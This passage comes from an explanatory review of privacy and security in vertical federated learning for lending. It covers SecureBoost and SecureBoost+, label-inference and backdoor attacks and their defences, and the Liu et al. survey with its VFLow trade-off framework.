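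The order of the values reveals less than the values themselves, but a decision tree uses little else. Weng and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the recovered information, and it was as accurate as one trained on the original data. This is a concern for an agency that hopes to be paid for its data, although the bank would still need the agency's answers to score new customers. The linear method is also vulnerable if its coordinator colludes with the bank. The attack could then recover all of the partner's training data on two of three datasets.

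Yang co-authored the main work on attacks in the other direction. *SecureBoost Hyperparameter Tuning via Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (Ren, Kang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a partner can infer labels from how often customers land in the same leaf. *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (Kang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) extended the work and reported that the attack inferred up to 84% of labels correctly. The partner only has to follow the protocol, keep the groupings and already know a few labels. An invoice agency, for example, might well know of a few firms that have failed.

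The 84% comes from an artificial dataset of 2,000 examples with 10 features, and from a model of 20 trees with a depth of 7, much deeper than the trees in the original experiments. The researchers scored the attack on a sample with equal numbers from each class, so guessing would be right half the time. The figure does not estimate the share of a real bank's defaulters that a partner could identify. Still, the attack shows that the purity of one tree is a poor measure of safety, because a partner can combine weak hints from many trees.

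### Defences and their price

Kang and colleagues tested two defences. One extends RL-SecureBoost by having the bank build several trees alone before the partners join. To see where leakage occurs, they trained 10 models of 50 trees each and found that the groupings followed the labels closely in the first few trees. The match then fell sharply and fluctuated. This supports the idea behind RL-SecureBoost better than the original proof does, but it also suggests that one local tree may be too few. With 10 local trees, leakage fell by 25.1% and the model's performance by 1.6%. Kang and colleagues do not make clear whether the 25.1% is a proportion or percentage points. Starting from 84% accuracy, the attack would still be right 63% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second.

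The other defence is a purity threshold. When the share of customers with the same outcome at a node exceeds the threshold, the bank finishes that branch without its partners. The threshold must be set carefully for loan data, because if 78% of all customers repay, any threshold below 0.78 excludes the partners before the first split.

Both defences reduce what the partner's data can contribute, so the bank has to choose how much accuracy to give up. Ren, Kang and their co-authors treat this as a search over six settings: the number of joint trees, the number of local trees, their depth, the share of customers sampled for each tree, the learning rate and the purity threshold. They score each combination on predictive performance, time spent on encrypted operations and the success of their own attack. A genetic algorithm then mixes and mutates the better combinations over 40 generations. The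 bank and its partners choose from the resulting set, in which improving any combination on one score would make it worse on another.

The 2023 paper compared these options only with standard settings, including the defaults of FATE and of a faster system called VF²Boost. In all of these settings, the bank already built one tree alone, as in RL-SecureBoost, yet they protected labels worse than any other method tested in the 2024 comparison. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that this remedy makes the protocol safe.

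Kang and colleagues also compared their search with ordinary alternatives. They used a measure that rewards a set of options for covering good trade-offs between the three scores:

| Method | Score on Credit 2 |
|---|---|
| Three standard settings | 0.094 |
| Grid search | 0.746 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.900 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.920 |

The standard settings score low partly because there are only three of them. Bayesian optimisation, a common method that uses earlier trials to choose the next one, did nearly as well as the new search. The search also has to train many trial models, which is a burden when encrypted training is slow. It measures leakage with one attack on labels, so a setting that scores well may still expose the agency's features.

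Pivot, a system that combines homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, gives stronger protection by hiding all the intermediate results, but Kang and colleagues consider such methods often too demanding for real use. Chamani and Papadopoulos instead moved the sensitive steps into trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Their versions ran 1.2 to 5.4 times faster than the encrypted ones and sent 5 to 49 times less data. However, the parties must trust the chip, and Weng and colleagues note that researchers have broken into Intel's version by observing side effects of its operation.

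### Making encryption cheaper

Chen Tianjian of WeBank told DigFin that, as a rough estimate, training that takes 10 hours without encryption would take at least 100 hours with it, and maybe 1,000. This was acceptable for WeBank's credit model, but Chen said it would limit uses that involve large amounts of data or frequent changes. Special hardware from the Hong Kong startup Clustar made the calculations four to five times faster in a trial.

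Chen and colleagues released SecureBoost+ in 2021 and presented a revised form at a 2024 conference. It saves time mainly by doing fewer encrypted operations. The original method encrypts *g* and *h* separately, although each ciphertext has room for far more than one value. SecureBoost+ packs both into one number. In decimal, for example, a customer with the values 3 and 2 becomes 3,002 and a customer with 5 and 1 becomes 5,001. The sum is 8,003, and the bank reads off the totals 8 and 3.

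The packed number must have enough room for the totals. For a million customers, *g* needs 74 bits and *h* needs 73. Of these, 53 bits hold the fraction and most of the rest allow for adding up a million values. Since *g* can be negative, the bank first adds a constant to every *g*, and later subtracts that constant once for each customer in the bin. A 1,024-bit key leaves 1,023 bits for the message, and one pair takes up 147 of them, about a seventh. To use the remaining space, the agency shifts and adds ciphertexts until one holds six pairs of totals before sending them back, so the bank decrypts once instead of 12 times.

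Histogram subtraction saves more work. When a split divides 1,000 customers into groups of 300 and 700, the agency adds up encrypted values only for the 300. It already has the totals for all 1,000, so it gets the larger group's totals by subtraction. Chen and colleagues calculated that the combined techniques cut encrypted computation by 75% and the number of ciphertexts the parties exchange by 78% for a million customers, 2,000 features, 32 bins and trees of depth 5.

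None of this changes the model, but SecureBoost+ also uses only 30% of the customers for each tree by default. It takes the 20% with the largest errors and a random 10% of the total from the rest. This makes it faster but no longer strictly lossless, and it may weaken privacy. Where most people pay, defaulters tend to have the largest errors after the first few trees, so a partner could learn something about who defaulted from which customers the bank keeps selecting.

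In the 2021 tests with Paillier encryption, SecureBoost+ reduced the time per tree by 84% to 96%, which makes it about 6 to 22 times faster. The gain was largest on the dataset with 2,000 features. Chen and colleagues give a range of 6 to 35 times in the latest version. The AUC on the training data fell by at most 0.006 compared with SecureBoost.

They also tried letting the parties take turns, so that each tree uses only one party's features. The bank needs no encryption for its own trees. This reduced the time per tree by a further 37% to 51% and lowered the AUC by at most another 0.005. It suits cases where both sides have useful features, but the agency knows the full structure of its own trees, including who ends up in each leaf. Kang and colleagues used this information to infer labels. In another variant, the agency builds the upper levels of each tree and the bank builds the lower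 ones. This reduced the time by only 9% to 23%, but it hides the final leaves from the agency.

If the full speed-up applied to Chen Tianjian's estimate, 100 hours would become about 3 to 17, and 1,000 hours about 29 to 167. The comparison is rough, since the best case would be faster than the 10 hours of unencrypted training. The estimate was not specifically about SecureBoost, and the measured times cover only building trees on two machines with a fast connection. The tests also used 1,024-bit keys, while the US standards agency NIST recommends 3,072 bits for long-term security. Longer keys slow every operation, but they would also leave room for 20 pairs of totals in each ciphertext.

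### FATE and newer systems

FATE's documentation describes the same basic exchange as the original paper. Chen and colleagues developed SecureBoost+ on FATE 1.6, and version 1.11.2 includes the defence in which the bank first trains trees on its own. A bank can therefore limit what its partners learn about the labels, but it still decrypts totals for their features.

Other developers have adopted this design. *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE* (2025) describes a version for NVIDIA's federated learning platform that runs the encryption on graphics processors. NVIDIA reports that it is 4.6 to 36 times faster than other companies' software on ordinary processors, and that the trees have the same structure as those trained on pooled data. The speedup makes the method more practical but doesn't improve privacy, because the active party still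 decrypts the totals.

Some recent research tries to reduce the leakage. *Guard-GBDT* (2025) uses secure multi-party computation to choose the splits, with approximations to reduce the overhead. Each party in a vertical federation can sort its own columns, so the method avoids the slow step of sorting encrypted features. It reveals the details of a split only to the party that owns the feature. *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) uses noise to protect both sides, whereas FederBoost added noise only to the features. The paper tests this protection with its own label-inference attack. Unlike SecureBoost, neither approach exactly matches pooled training.

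## What the survey of vertical federated learning found

By 2022 researchers had proposed dozens of vertical methods besides SecureBoost, but most surveys of federated learning dealt with the horizontal kind. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) set out to cover the whole vertical field in *Vertical Federated Learning*, including how well the methods work, how efficient they are, what private data they leak and where companies use them. The nine authors came from Tsinghua University, WeBank, the software company AsiaInfo and HKUST, with Yang named last. IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering published the survey in 2024.

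### One description for many methods

Liu and colleagues describe vertical methods with a single formula. Each party *k* runs a local model *G*ₖ on its own features *x*ₖ, and the active party feeds the outputs into a combining module *F*:

prediction = *F*(*G*₁(*x*₁), *G*₂(*x*₂), …, *G*ₖ(*x*ₖ)).

In the survey's splitVFL category, the module has its own trainable weights. It is usually the last part of a neural network, a model made of successive layers of weighted sums. In aggVFL, the module is a fixed rule, such as adding up the parties' scores and converting the total to a probability. SecureBoost belongs to aggVFL. Each party's local model is its share of the trees, and the fixed rule is to pick the split with the largest gain.

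A reader can follow a neural network's training round by hand if each party has one feature and one weight. Suppose an invoice agency and a bank train a splitVFL model on data from a single firm, which defaulted.

1. The agency's feature is 2 and its weight is 0.5, so its output is 1, which it sends to the bank. The bank's feature is 4 and its weight is 0.25, so its output is also 1.
2. The bank's combining module has a weight of 0.4 for the agency's output and −0.4 for its own. The score is 0, which means a default probability of 0.5. The label is 1, so the error is −0.5.
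3. The bank multiplies the error by each output to get the gradients for the module's weights, both −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise to 0.45 and −0.35.
4. The bank multiplies the error by 0.4, the old weight on the agency's output, and sends the result, −0.2, to the agency.
5. The agency multiplies −0.2 by its feature and gets −0.4, so it raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.54. The bank lowers its own local weight from 0.25 to 0.17 in the same way.

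The model now gives this firm a default probability of 0.56. In practice the parties process a batch of firms at a time and repeat the round until the model stops improving.

### Five levels of privacy

The agency's output and the −0.2 it gets back are the intermediate results of this round. Liu and colleagues rank protocols by how much of this information they leave exposed:

| Level | What the parties protect | What stays exposed |
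|---|---|---|
| P-0 | Features, but not everything else | The labels, or some party's model |
| P-1 | Raw data and models | All the outputs and gradients they send each other |
| P-2 | Also the messages, usually by encryption | Values a party sees in its own calculations, such as gradients summed over a batch |
| P-3 | Everything during training | The finished models |
| P-4 | Training and the finished models | Only the predictions |

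SecureBoost is at P-2, because the parties exchange ciphertexts but the bank sees the decrypted gradient totals. Pivot, the slower tree method that hides intermediate results, is at P-3, and its enhanced version reaches P-4. Liu and colleagues warn that the computation required for P-4 limits its speed and scale.

Attacks on labels show why the levels matter. At P-1 in aggVFL, the gradient that the bank returns for each firm is the prediction error for that firm, the same number *g* that SecureBoost encrypts. The agency can infer the labels from the sign of *g* with up to 100% accuracy.

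P-2 hides the individual errors, but in a linear model the agency may still see one total per feature for each batch. The 2019 argument that such totals give too few equations holds for a sum over thousands of firms but not for a small batch. Suppose a batch has two firms, and the agency's two features are 1 and 2 for the first firm and 3 and 1 for the second. If the totals are 1 and −0.5, the agency can solve

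*e*₁ + 3*e*₂ = 1 and 2*e*₁ + *e*₂ = −0.5,

which gives errors of −0.5 and 0.5. The first firm defaulted and the second did not. For neural networks, an attacker can guess the labels, calculate the gradients they would produce and adjust the guess until these match the real ones.

P-3 hides the batch totals too, but the agency keeps its trained local model. With a few labelled examples, it can add a final layer and train the combined model to predict the remaining labels.

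The bank can also try to infer the agency's features. If a linear model gives a firm a score of 1.3 and the bank's own part is 0.9, the agency's part must be 0.4. If the bank also knows that the agency has one feature, with a weight of 0.2, it can work out that the feature's value is 2. For more complex models, the attacker adjusts a guess at the features until the model produces the observed prediction. Encrypting the training messages doesn't prevent this, because the attack uses the finished model. The bank must either know the agency's model, as it does at P-0, or have enough similar data to build an imitation.

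Many of the label attacks in the survey need extra information, such as labelled examples. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a label enumeration attack that needs no labelled examples. The partner sorts its own records into as many clusters as there are labels and lists every way of assigning labels to clusters. For each assignment, it trains a simulated model for one round and compares its gradients with those from the real training. The closest match indicates the right assignment. There are only two possible assignments for a yes-or-no label, but 3,628,800 for ten labels. A shortcut that handles two clusters at a time reduces the ten-label case to 190 simulated models.

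The attack was right 91.5% to 96.5% of the time on a breast cancer dataset. It was right 81% to 94% of the time on the larger of the two credit datasets used to test SecureBoost, but this is much weaker evidence that the attack works. Jiang and colleagues put the ratio between the two classes in that dataset at close to 10 to 1, so guessing that nobody is in financial trouble would be right about 91% of the time. They do not report how many of the people in financial trouble the attack identified.

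Their tests of defences are more worrying for lenders. Adding noise to the gradients or sending only the largest ones did little to stop the attack. They also had the active party secretly swap the labels before training, so that the partner could find the two groups but not tell which was which. On the breast cancer data, the partner could then only guess. The swap failed on the credit data because the larger group is obviously the people who pay. The attack applies to logistic regression and neural networks, and they did not test it on trees.

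### Why encryption does not stop sabotage

Encryption keeps a partner from reading values, but the partner can still send false ones. In a backdoor attack, a party trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden pattern, called the trigger, appears in its data. A dishonest data partner could then get a loan approved by adding the trigger to an applicant's record.

In one backdoor attack described in the survey, the partner needs to know only one record that has the label it wants. It puts the trigger on some of its training records. When it receives the gradients for those records, it replaces them with the gradient for the known record, so its local model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The gradients can stay encrypted because the partner only has to copy them. Liu and colleagues conclude that cryptographic defences generally fail against this attack because they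 preserve the results of the computation, including corrupted ones. Adding noise weakens backdoors but also makes the model less accurate.

Later tests suggest that the danger from backdoor attacks is real but that researchers have measured it badly. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran nine published attacks under the same conditions. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that researchers split artificially between parties, and five datasets whose features divide more naturally. Earlier papers had often reported success rates above 80% on CIFAR-10, but only two of the nine attacks reached that level in these tests. Results also varied widely between datasets. One attack succeeded 99% of the time on a dataset with two classes and 7% on one with 18.

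Six of the nine attacks exceeded 80% on the two-class dataset, which is the closest to a yes-or-no loan decision. Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a trigger with no effect would probably score about 50% when averaged over both classes. Even so, the low averages elsewhere should not reassure a lender much.

Zhao and colleagues also object that every attack requires knowledge a passive party should not have, such as which records belong to the target class. They argue that none of the attacks is feasible if the passive party knows nothing about the task. Jiang and colleagues instead assume that a passive party usually knows the type of task and the number of labels. Jiang's assumption seems more realistic for lending. An invoice agency working with a bank could easily guess that the model predicts default, and the agency may know of firms that have failed.

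The attacks that worked best in the tests sent outputs that were easy to tell from honest ones, which gives the active party some help in detecting them. However, none of the eight defences kept the model accurate while also stopping the attacks and restoring the correct predictions. On the 18-class dataset, one defence reduced the average attack success rate from 20% to 6% but also cut the model's accuracy from 63% to 0.3%.

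### Obstacles outside the laboratory

The first practical limit in the survey is the shortage of labelled customers whom all parties share, which tends to get worse as partners are added. To work around this, some methods first train the local models on unlabelled or unshared records, and others estimate the missing features and labels.

Every party must also take part in each prediction. To avoid this, the active party can train its own model to imitate the joint one, a technique called knowledge distillation. It can then score customers without the other parties, but its model may be less accurate than the joint one.

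Communication is slow because encrypted values are large and the parties may be far apart. To reduce the delay, the parties can update their local models several times between exchanges, or compress what they send, as SecureBoost+ does by packing values together. In one-shot methods, each partner sends a condensed representation of every record only once, and the active party trains on these representations. Liu and colleagues point out that the active party then keeps them permanently, so the partners need to test how much of the original data someone could reconstruct from them.

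Irureta, Azkune and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Predefined Experts*, address both the missing rows and the repeated exchanges. They write that complete overlap between parties "rarely holds in real-world scenarios". Their system has a small classifier for each combination of parties that might hold data on a customer. With a bank and two partners, there are four combinations: the bank alone, the bank with either partner, and all three. Another component learns how much weight to give each classifier. The local models are already trained and stay fixed, so the partners send these models' outputs only once during training.

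With missing data, the system was up to 5 percentage points more accurate than earlier ones, depending on the dataset. But Irureta and colleagues tested it on photographs and breast cancer records with simulated gaps, so their results do not show how well real partners' customer lists overlap. The number of classifiers also doubles with each new partner. The survey's warning about one-shot methods applies to the outputs the partners share.

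The question of how to pay partners, which Yang raised in 2019, was still open. The main proposals use the Shapley value, which credits each contributor with its average improvement to the model over every order in which the contributors could join. An exact calculation for 20 features requires evaluating more than a million combinations, so Liu and colleagues consider it hard to apply in practice.

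Researchers also lack realistic data. The survey lists 23 commonly used datasets, but only two have features of different kinds that divide naturally between two parties. One contains images and their tags, and the other contains sound and ground vibrations from vehicles. For the rest, including the credit datasets used to test SecureBoost, researchers have no standard way to divide the features. An even split may give the two parties more similar information than a bank and an invoice agency would have.

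Companies have built federated learning platforms that cannot work together because they use different encryption and training protocols. An invoice agency that works with several banks might have to install a different system for each. Liu and colleagues write that this incompatibility turns data silos into "platform silos", and they suggest common standards or add-on software that connects the platforms.

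Surveys by other groups found many of the same problems. In *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2023) divide the field into five layers, from hardware to applications. The first author is Liu Yang, not Qiang Yang. They treat payment as a phase of the process and call for faster hardware, fair incentives and reliable ways to verify the work. By their definition, a vertical model should outperform the one a party could train alone. The SecureBoost experiments lack this comparison. In *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024) say that the survey by Liu and colleagues omits some of the latest work on security and practical use. They too list few shared customers, scarce labels and heavy communication as obstacles, and add delays when some parties compute more slowly than others.

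### From lossless training to a trade-off

Liu and colleagues bring these concerns together in a framework called VFLow. In simplified form, it asks for the model and protocol that

minimise prediction error, subject to leakage ≤ εₚ, cost ≤ εₑ and bias ≤ ε_b.

Leakage is what a chosen set of attacks can recover despite the defences. Cost covers computation and communication, and bias means unfair treatment of some groups of people. The three ε values are the most leakage, cost and bias the parties will accept. A strict limit on leakage might require P-4, for example, but P-4 might exceed the cost limit. The parties would then have to relax a limit or accept a less accurate model.

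VFLow helps the parties organise these choices but does not make them. The survey does not propose values for the limits, and a leakage score covers only the attacks included in the evaluation. A system that met its leakage limit in 2022 could exceed it once the label enumeration attack was added.

This is a considerable change from 2019, when Yang and colleagues presented their vertical method as both lossless and private. In VFLow, leakage is measured and limited, and the parties get whatever accuracy they can within those limits. The theorem that SecureBoost is lossless still holds, but it concerns only accuracy. The survey concludes that no known defence is at once effective against all attacks, lossless and highly efficient.

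*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger protection by combining secure multi-party computation with differential privacy, but it requires three servers and adds noise to training. Each party runs its local model unencrypted and splits the outputs into random-looking shares for the servers. The servers train the combining module together without seeing any party's outputs, and add the noise to its gradients. This protects the data as long as the servers follow the protocol and no two of them collude.

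On CIFAR-10, an attack that tried to tell whether a given record was in the training data had an AUC of 0.68 against an unprotected model and about 0.51, close to guessing, against the protected ones. Protection lowered accuracy from 90% to 70–74%, or from 91% to 77–82% when the researchers had first trained the local models on more similar images. Jin and colleagues describe the privacy setting for these figures as relatively loose. Adding the noise before the outputs left each party gave far worse accuracy, about 24% in a longer test.

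With fixed local models, each batch of 128 images took about 15 seconds and required 450 to 475 megabytes of communication. When the parties also updated their local models, a batch took 133 seconds and required 6.2 gigabytes, and accuracy rose by less than one percentage point at this privacy setting. At those speeds, 20 passes through 40,000 images would take about 25 hours with fixed local models and nearly 10 days with updates. Jin and colleagues ran the secure computation on a single thread of a laptop, so servers should be faster. They tested only images, and the loss of accuracy on a bank's customer tables could be quite different.
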